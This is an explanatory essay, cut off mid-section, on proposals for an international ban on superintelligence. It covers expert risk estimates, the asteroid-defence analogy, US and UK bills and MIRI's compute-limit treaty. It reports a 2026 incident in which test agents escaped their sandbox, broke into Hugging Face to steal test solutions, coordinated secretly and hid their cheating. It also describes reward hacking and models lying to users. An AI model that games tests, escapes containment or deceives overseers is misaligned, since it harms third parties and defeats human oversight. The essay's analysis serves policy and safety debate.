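# Could the World Ban AGI, and Could Enhanced Humans or Uploads Be a Safer Route to Superintelligence?

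## The proposal and the danger it answers

A ban on artificial general intelligence is a proposed international agreement under which states would stop anyone, including themselves, from building AI that outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. Its backers include Nobel laureates, members of the US Congress and the UK House of Lords, and more than 70,000 signatories of a public statement. Most want a halt, which would ban advancing AI toward superintelligence until stated conditions are met.

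The second part of the proposal is about how to use the time a ban would provide. Researchers could spend it working out how to make superintelligent AI safe. Some backers would also, or instead, have humanity reach superintelligence by raising human intelligence or copying a human brain into a computer, hoping that a mind with human origins would be easier to trust.

### Terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as humans across all cognitive work. Even an excellent chess program is not AGI, but a single system that could do the desk work of an accountant, a patent lawyer and a structural engineer as well as they do would be much closer. Forecasters need a definition they can check, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a demanding test. In every mainly non-physical occupation,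 a system on sale to the public must beat a worker at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

A *superintelligence* is a mind far better than the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The chess engine Stockfish already has that kind of lead over every human player, and a superintelligence would also have it in science, engineering, persuasion and strategy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

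*Alignment* means making an AI pursue the goals its makers or humanity intend. Suppose a developer who wants working programs rewards a system each time its program passes a test. If the system learns to earn the reward by copying the answer, that is an alignment failure.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same ability with less training compute. For example, matching DeepSeek-R1 with 10²⁴ FLOP would be a fourfold gain. As methods improve, developers can train stronger models under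 a fixed cap on training compute.

### AI in late 2026

The strongest models now work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks with little supervision, alone or in large groups. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Rendall and colleagues think coding agents' role in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of AI speeding up its own development. Progress has tended to be faster than forecast. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, against 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, the evaluation group METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from wide release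 in April because of its skill at cyberattacks. In Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as confirming that the model got into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours.

Much of the later politics refers to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had made the models less likely to refuse such work for the test, and ran them in a closed environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages, used it to get online, and worked out that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to their test. They then broke into Hugging Face and took the solutions. Axios' *OpenAI saw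 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI let METR investigate for six days, and METR published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised, unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. To METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers, which differs slightly from OpenAI's first account of the motive.

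According to Axios's account of OpenAI's own technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, and staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. The report also describes how OpenAI's training may have encouraged the behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

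### The case for a halt

The best-known statement of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president. Their thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". People can reach the same policy from a milder position, and most do. Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

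1. Superintelligence may come soon.
2. Nobody can reliably align it.
3. A failure could not be undone.
4. Any builder endangers everyone.

Several leading companies have said that they mean to build superintelligence. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, answering in April and May 2026, gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Sceptics mostly doubt how fast things would move after that. Rendall and colleagues point to the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against the idea of runaway self-improvement, and to analysts who stress that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to forecast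 a date, and their case doesn't depend on one. A late date weakens the argument for acting this year more than the argument for a ban. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because monitoring gets harder as chips spread and methods improve.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can align a superintelligence, and they begin with how developers make a model. No one writes its behaviour line by line. Training starts from billions of random numbers, called weights, and an automatic process repeatedly adjusts each one toward outputs that score well. The resulting model works, but no one can read the weights and tell how it will act in a new situation. Training also shapes goals only indirectly. Natural selection led our ancestors to energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar, but once people controlled their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste without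 providing energy. An AI that learned to win human approval might likewise end up with a goal that only coincided with approval during training. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) suggests that such an AI might drug people so that they express happiness.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, objects that evolution had no engineer who could stop the process, look at the results and add test cases. Kraus's stronger objection is that AI could help with the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to find the solution by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell good proposals from bad ones. Kraus thinks this claims too much, and it is hard to rule out a system that is clever enough to be useful and safe enough to use. Nobody has shown that alignment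 is impossible. But the events of July showed that a leading company could accidentally reward cheating, even in systems far weaker than the ones at issue. Kraus also remarked, in December 2025, that the ancestors of superintelligence had so far been comparatively harmless chat assistants, which is much less reassuring now.

Engineers usually learn from accidents, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would allow no second try. They compare it to a space probe, whose faults may show only after launch, when nobody can reach it. Developers can safely test only AIs that couldn't take over, so good behaviour in those tests is weak evidence about the first AI that could. Kraus replies that this assumes a sharp break between the two kinds. If ability rises gradually, the lessons of each generation may carry over to the next. Intelligence also isn't the same as power, since companies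 can guard their models better, cheap AI monitors can read what a stronger system writes, and other AIs might resist one that tried to seize control.

The people who worry most about AI also disagree on how bad the outcome would be. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a hostile review from within the AI safety community, grants that advocates still widely expect a superintelligence to be able and inclined to dominate the world, but says they argue over whether extinction would follow. That disagreement matters less to the case for a halt than it seems, since permanently losing control would be as irreversible as extinction.

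The break-in is evidence for both sides. In the book's fictional takeover story, investigators keep blaming human hackers for an AI's attacks, which Kraus found implausible. Hugging Face's staff recognised the intruder as an AI agent and stopped it. But people at OpenAI had seen an alarm weeks earlier and let the test run.

**Any builder.** This premise, that superintelligence would be dangerous whoever built it, depends on the two before it. If a careful laboratory could align a superintelligence and a careless one could not, it would matter a great deal who got there first, and a country might reasonably race. In 2024 a commission that reports to the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues answer that racing lowers safety standards, and that the AI, rather than any country, might win. If they are right, a halt has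 to be global. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and far above the risks that regulators tolerate in the nuclear industry, for example. Their argument therefore doesn't require certainty, but it depends heavily on whether 10% is a reasonable estimate.

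### What experts say about the risk

The most quoted numbers come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. One question asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. In a separate question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example.

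The survey has critics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* places it in the context of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons, and reports the complaint that speculation about the far future distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method by noting that everyone who finished the survey answered two questions of this kind, and that the medians were 5% for three of the four wordings used and 10% for the other.

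In a 2025 survey, University College London researchers asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3.4% named existential risk and another 4.0% named alignment and control, while malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%. These results are evidence against the idea that the field is preoccupied with extinction. They don't show that researchers dismiss the risk, because respondents were naming their greatest worry, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry more about fraud.

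The newest figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from a panel that answered between May 19 and June 10, 2026, before the break-in. The panel answered a narrower question about the likelihood of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Its answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the "rapid" one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

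| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures can't be compared directly with the 2023 numbers, because a world in which AI took control but killed few people would count under the older question and not under this one. Still, the 10% that Scher and colleagues start from is the median expert's estimate for this century if progress is rapid.

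Individual estimates of the probability of "doom" vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at over 95%, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio at 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10–25% and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at under 0.01%, and it warns that they don't all mean the same thing by the word. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) records broad agreement that the AI of the time could not escape human control, but no agreement on whether AI could do so in the next several years, with opinions ranging from implausible to likely.

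### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which became the standard text calling for a ban. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists widely agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

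Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, a pioneer of the field, among the signatories, along with Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, among them five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. The Future of Life Institute's tally has since passed 70,000. The list is so broad partly because the preamble offers many reasons to sign, including economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and extinction. A person can sign without accepting all four premises above. The text doesn't specify who would judge the scientific consensus or how anyone would enforce the prohibition.

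After the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies made a more modest request in "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Fortune (2026), they want the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September, proposing to ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) likens to the existing one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

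## The comparison with an asteroid

Campaigners for a halt often compare superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made the comparison in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, a 2023 essay for TIME. He asked readers to suppose that astronomers had found a large asteroid, and that half of them gave it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Most people would expect a mission to deflect it. Tegmark wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI the same odds, but that the main responses had been "denial, mockery, and resignation". The title refers to a 2021 satirical film in which scientists have a workable plan to deflect an incoming object but lose out to lobbyists and celebrity gossip.

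As premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. If half of all astronomers gave an incoming asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, humanity would mobilise to deflect it, and would be right to.
2. Half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction.
3. The two threats don't differ in any way that would make mobilising right in one case and wrong in the other.
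4. So humanity should mobilise against the threat from AI.

Tegmark defends the third premise by rewording common objections as remarks about a real asteroid: it won't hit us for a long time, it's valuable, and talking about it distracts from more pressing problems. In 2023, Tegmark wanted only a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. Campaigners now use the same reasoning to argue for a ban.

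The second premise is a little too strong. Tegmark took the figure from the 2022 edition of the AI Impacts survey. In the 2023 edition, the median was 5% for most wordings of the question, and that included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. But few people would ignore an asteroid with a 5% chance of ending civilisation, so the argument depends much more on the other two premises. Governments have rules for real asteroids, which give an idea of how much risk they think justifies action.

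### How planetary defence works

Planetary defence starts with telescopes, many of them funded by NASA, that scan the sky for moving points of light. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, estimate that astronomers have found well over 90% of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide, but only about 30% of those between 140 metres and a kilometre. Objects over a kilometre wide strike about once every 500,000 years. Observers send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center, a central clearing house. Three groups (one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency and one in Italy) independently calculate each object's orbit and its chance of hitting Earth.

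Two international bodies, both dating from 2014, handle what comes next. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links the observatories and orbit specialists and issues warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies, now 20 of them, to advise on deflection. They proposed thresholds for action in IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017):

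| Response | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | over 1% | over 10 m | no limit |
| Governments begin preparing on the ground | over 10% | over 20 m | within 20 years |
| SMPAG begins planning space missions | over 1% | over 50 m | within 50 years |

The groups describe 1% as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. Mission planning starts at a lower probability than preparation on the ground, presumably because a mission takes much longer to prepare.

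Neither IAWN nor SMPAG can order a launch. IAWN informs the UN's space office, which informs member states, and SMPAG only makes recommendations. The Outer Space Institute points out that one member could interfere with SMPAG's advice because the group works by consensus. Byers and Boley find no agreement on who would check the science and make the decision, or on what would happen if a permanent member of the Security Council used its veto. A capable state might launch without approval, and at least one nuclear power has indicated that it would probably "launch first, litigate second", according to Arms Control Law's *Planetary Defense and International Law* (2018).

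Nobody had tried to deflect an asteroid until September 2022, when NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos at more than 22,000 kilometres per hour. Dimorphos is about 150 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid. Each orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, and the collision cut that by 33 minutes. The same kind of push could protect Earth by slightly changing the time an asteroid takes to circle the Sun. Over several years the difference would build up until the asteroid reached the point where its path crosses Earth's when Earth was somewhere else, which is why early warning matters so much.

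The European probe Hera has now reached Dimorphos. Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) explains that Hera will help determine the asteroid's mass, which researchers need to predict how other asteroids would respond to an impact. DART has demonstrated deflection only for small bodies. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was about ten kilometres wide, which would give it roughly 300,000 times the volume of Dimorphos.

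### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The system had its first serious test in early 2025. A telescope in Chile spotted asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after it passed Earth. The orbit specialists soon found a small chance that it would hit Earth on December 22, 2032. Most of the figures below come from *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA. Those for the days after the estimated risk peaked come from Sky at Night Magazine's *Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025).

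| Date | Chance of hitting Earth | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% | First calculations |
| January 21, 2025 | 0.55% | |
| January 28 | 1.2% | NASA notifies US agencies |
| January 29 | 1.3% | IAWN notifies the UN |
| Early February | 1.9% | SMPAG meets |
| February 18 | 3.1% | Peak |
| February 19 | 1.5% | |
| February 20 | 0.28% | |
| February 23 | 0.005% | |
| February 24 | 0.004% | IAWN gives the all-clear |

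It is normal for an asteroid's impact probability to rise and then suddenly fall. At first this asteroid could have been on any of a wide range of orbits. As measurements narrowed the range, Earth was still inside it and took up a larger share, so the probability rose. Better measurements then moved the range away from Earth, and the probability collapsed. Specialists expected this pattern. In January, NASA analyst Davide Farnocchia estimated a 70% chance that the probability would pass 1%.

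Kofler writes in *Near Earth Asteroids* that the UN had never before sent its member states such a warning. A direct hit could have caused severe blast damage up to 80 kilometres away, but nobody began building a spacecraft. SMPAG met on February 5 and judged it premature to recommend missions, although the asteroid had passed the group's threshold. Astronomers could go on observing until April or May, so waiting would lose little time. Meanwhile, at least 63 telescopes and other instruments produced more than 500 published observations.

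The next step would have been harder if the odds had stayed high. Borzych describes a study of possible missions, which found that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could in theory have reached the asteroid in February 2027. The engineer who led the study said that current technology didn't allow such a fast response.

The asteroid is now harmless. When it faded from view in 2025, it still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. The Webb space telescope found it again in February 2026, and *JWST observations of asteroid 2024 YR4 rule out a 2032 lunar impact* gives a predicted miss distance of about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre.

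The episode only partly supports Tegmark's first premise. Governments do take small probabilities seriously, and they have agreed in advance which ones warrant attention. But they responded to a 3.1% chance of losing a city by observing the asteroid more closely, which settled the matter within two months. Nobody has faced a 10% chance of extinction, so the belief that humanity would mobilise is a reasonable guess, though the film Tegmark chose is about people failing to mobilise.

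### Where the two threats differ

Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from measurements and the laws of motion. On February 18 the three groups' estimates were 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%, and within a week they all agreed that the risk was negligible. Estimates of the danger from AI are judgements, and those of well-known experts range from almost zero to near certainty. No upcoming observation would bring these experts into agreement. Astronomers can also study an asteroid without changing its path, whereas researchers learn most about more powerful AI by building it.

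Tegmark's example therefore gains some credibility from real astronomy. If half of all astronomers gave an asteroid at least a 10% chance of ending humanity and the rest thought it harmless, most people would ask what was wrong with the calculation. But even for asteroids, the calculation covers only whether one would hit, and judging whether the impact would cause extinction would also take some guesswork. Baum (2018), in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, found major uncertainty about what a strike would do to people, and noted that some studies leave out possibilities such as an explosion that accidentally starts a nuclear war.

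An asteroid impact would bring no benefits, so deflecting it is worthwhile if we can afford to. Superintelligence might cure diseases and end poverty, and a halt would delay that. Tegmark accepts this potential but replies that people would only get the benefits if the AI were aligned, so they lose little by waiting until it is. His argument is persuasive if the wait is short and alignment is unlikely without it. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence would probably be safe would expect each year of delay to lead to deaths it could have prevented.

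Unlike an asteroid, AI has investors, employees and governments behind it. Tegmark thinks this support influences experts too, since most AI researchers receive money from large technology companies, directly or through grants. He also offers a more innocent explanation, that people find it hard to foresee exponential change or to fear what they have never experienced. Some people would even welcome AI as humanity's successor, a position with no real parallel in planetary defence.

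**Who has to act.** The economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) is about global public goods, which benefit people in every country whether or not they helped to pay. Barrett sorts them by what it takes to supply them. Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, reproduces the scheme:

| Type of good | What supply depends on | Example | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
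| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or group | Asteroid defence | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest country's effort | Eradicating a disease | Usually |
| Aggregate effort | All countries' efforts added together | Limiting climate change | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No |

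*Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a commentary in Resources published after the 2007 Bali climate talks, describes a hypothetical huge asteroid that is 25 years away and would almost certainly wipe out humanity. It argues that someone would surely pay to deflect the asteroid, because even a single country would gain by doing the whole job alone. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, is less sure, since leaders would rather have another capable country pay. But this reluctance is a much smaller obstacle than those a halt to AGI development would face.

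A halt requires mutual restraint, and if any builder would endanger everyone, it is only as strong as its weakest link. Smallpox shows how demanding that can be. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, and the disease would have survived if health workers hadn't isolated the patient and vaccinated the people around him. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and according to the Resources commentary, the world probably couldn't have eradicated smallpox after that. A halt would be harder in one way, because health workers could stop once the virus was gone, while inspectors would have to keep working for as long as the halt lasted. The number of weak links depends on how many states could build superintelligence.

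The technical work of making superintelligence safe does resemble the asteroid problem. Grace, who later led the AI Impacts survey, classes it as a single best effort, since one country's solution could serve everyone. In a race, though, a country that found a solution might be too slow to use it. The restraint needed to prevent a race is harder to obtain, but Grace cites the taboo on nuclear weapons as a precedent. No state has used them since 1945, even when doing so would have brought a military advantage. Grace's analysis assumes that governments lead AI development. Today companies do, so each government would have to restrain its own industry as well as itself.

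Anomaly also argues that the idea of a public good works best for outcomes that everyone can see are beneficial, whatever their moral views, and that Barrett stretches it too far by including international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. People who think superintelligence would be safe and valuable would make the same objection to calling a ban on AI a public good. Barrett's list is also awkward for those who want to ban AGI and pursue human enhancement instead, because it treats a ban on enhancing people as a benefit to the world.

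**Power.** Deflecting an asteroid would cost money and might damage political trust. A very large one might require a nuclear explosion, and the Arms Control Association's *Planetary Defense* warns that a nuclear programme against asteroids would severely strain nuclear weapons treaties. But deflection would not leave any country weaker than its rivals. A halt to AGI development would require the leading companies and states to give up an advantage that they may think decisive. Tegmark answers that the contest is "a suicide race whose only winner is 'it'". On that view a government would lose nothing by stopping, but a government that expected to control its own superintelligence would disagree and see a great deal to lose.

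### How much risk justifies action

Defenders of the comparison can reply that it concerns only how much risk justifies action, not how easy the action would be. This addresses several of the differences. Lobbying and the need for many countries to cooperate make a halt less likely, but they don't make it wrong.

The reply doesn't deal with all of them, because whether an action is justified depends partly on its downsides and how likely it is to work. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths. If a halt had a one-in-five chance of removing that danger, it would save 160 million lives on average, which would justify enormous expense. At a 0.01% risk, the same halt would save 160,000, and the medical advances it delayed could easily matter more. The case for a halt therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk, which is where AI differs most from an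 asteroid.

A weaker version of Tegmark's argument still holds. Space agencies have agreed to start planning when an asteroid that might destroy a city has a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Even assuming slow progress in AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Anyone who accepts both the asteroid rule and that estimate should want governments to prepare ways to stop AI development, including the agreements and inspections that would take years to set up.

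Even if the comparison supports preparing, it can't show that the world should halt now. SMPAG held off at about 1.9% because it knew that better data would arrive within months and that it could still plan a mission afterwards. With AI, nobody knows when the risk will become clear or whether there will still be time to act when it does. The case for halting before then depends on how likely the evidence is to come too late.

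## What exactly would be forbidden

A ban on superintelligence needs a rule that engineers can follow and courts can apply before anyone has built one. The rule can forbid superintelligence itself, forbid abilities that would bring it closer, or limit the inputs, mainly computing power and research. The bills now before the US Congress and the UK Parliament focus on superintelligence itself and the abilities leading to it, while MIRI's draft treaty focuses on the inputs.

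### Forbidding the result

The US bill's definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill in early September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". By September 23, when they introduced the bill, the definition was AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any AI able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

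The change matters because the first version would also have banned AGI, meaning AI that matches humans. Neither version specifies which humans to compare the AI with. Few accountants are also competent patent lawyers and structural engineers, so an AI that was merely competent at every profession would exceed any single person across most domains. If the comparison is with the best specialist in each field, the ban would apply only to a much stronger AI.

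Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would forbid developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it remains in committee. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) notes that a strong AI law would still need President Trump's signature. Trump told the UN in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

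Britain's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence without comparing AI with humans. ControlAI drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on September 8, 2026. It defines a superintelligence as an AI that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition directly addresses people's fear that nobody could stop a superintelligence.

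It may also cover AI that nobody would call superintelligent. A model that could do to British intelligence what Mythos reportedly did to the US National Security Agency would arguably have "circumvented" it, and a court would have to decide whether that amounted to serious damage. An earlier amendment that Sobel backed was narrower. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes its target as AI that can compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upset international stability, so a hacking tool under its owner's control would not have counted.

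The British bill has little chance of becoming law. Bills from individual MPs rarely do, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government will not support the bill but is considering narrower measures.

Developers find out what a model can do by training it, so a ban on building superintelligence might only catch people who had already built it. ControlAI's bill would address this by criminalising reckless development as well as intentional development. To prove recklessness, prosecutors would have to show a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence, and that a reasonable person with the same knowledge wouldn't have gone ahead. The court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved one of the dangerous skills listed in the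 bill. Following a voluntary safety code would be no defence to a charge of intentional development, and individuals could face life in prison.

### Forbidding dangerous abilities

Besides superintelligence itself, the British bill restricts four abilities: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. An AI counts as having one of these abilities only if it can use it without meaningful human direction. The US bill has a similar list. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions.

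Evaluators can already test for many of these abilities, but nobody has a test for superintelligence. A rule about abilities also applies however a developer achieves them, so developers could not avoid it by using a new training method.

But current models already have some of the abilities on these lists. Scher and colleagues note that models lie to users despite developers' best efforts to prevent it. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. A literal ban on AI that can deceive humans would probably cover most chatbots on sale. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the new federal department it would create might have to decide how much deception to allow.

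Dangerous abilities are also hard to separate from useful ones. An AI that gets better at finding faults in programs also gets better at exploiting them. ControlAI's bill would therefore have the Home Secretary write rules for any ability likely to produce "transferable gains" in a dangerous skill. Developers would also have to screen their training data and avoid rewarding dangerous behaviour. Depending on how broadly the Home Secretary read these powers, they could stop most improvement in general-purpose AI or might change little. The bill tries to limit this discretion by requiring the minister to publish the reasoning behind the rules, including evidence that they go no further than necessary, and to review it at least every six months.

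Tests of ability have the same timing problem, because evaluators need a finished or half-finished model to test. Scher and colleagues argue that no one can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a ban has to stop developers well before that point. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones. This is a large part of why they favor limiting what goes into a model.

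### The MIRI draft

The treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 opens with a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. Its detailed rules cover training, chips and research.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Post-training with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
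| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only at monitored sites |
| Research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier | Restricted or banned |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. One H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the rule would not affect ordinary users.

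*Post-training* is the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a huge body of text, for example to teach it to follow instructions or reason through hard problems. It has its own limit, ten times lower, presumably because it can add a great deal of ability with relatively little computing. Without that limit, a company could keep improving a powerful model from before the ban without ever starting a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

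The limit on cluster size helps enforce the limits on training by making large runs slow. An H100 can do very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so a group with 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But it could reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks and the monitoring threshold in a week. A determined group could therefore break the post-training rule, and catching it would depend on informants and intelligence work.

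These limits are low by industry standards. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over ten times the new ceiling. Two well-known models from 2025 were closer to the limit but still above it. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about five times, or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low partly because they count both models as near the frontier of the time. They don't know how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low.

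The MIRI draft would leave existing models in use, even those over the limit. Developers could also keep building AI for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, calls banning advances in AI a "profound mistake" because better AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. These exceptions answer part of that complaint, but people would still lose the benefits of stronger general-purpose models.

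However, leaving existing models alone was safer in November 2025 than it would be now. Scher and colleagues designed the draft for a world in which no model could yet do catastrophic harm just by being run, and they warned that a later halt might also need controls on use. The Hugging Face break-in came eight months later. Governments that adopted the draft today would have to decide which existing models people could still run, and the draft gives much less guidance on this than on training.

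### How a fixed limit weakens

A limit on training compute gets weaker as methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *g* each year, a run of *C* operations after *t* years matches a run of *C* × *g*ᵗ operations at the start.

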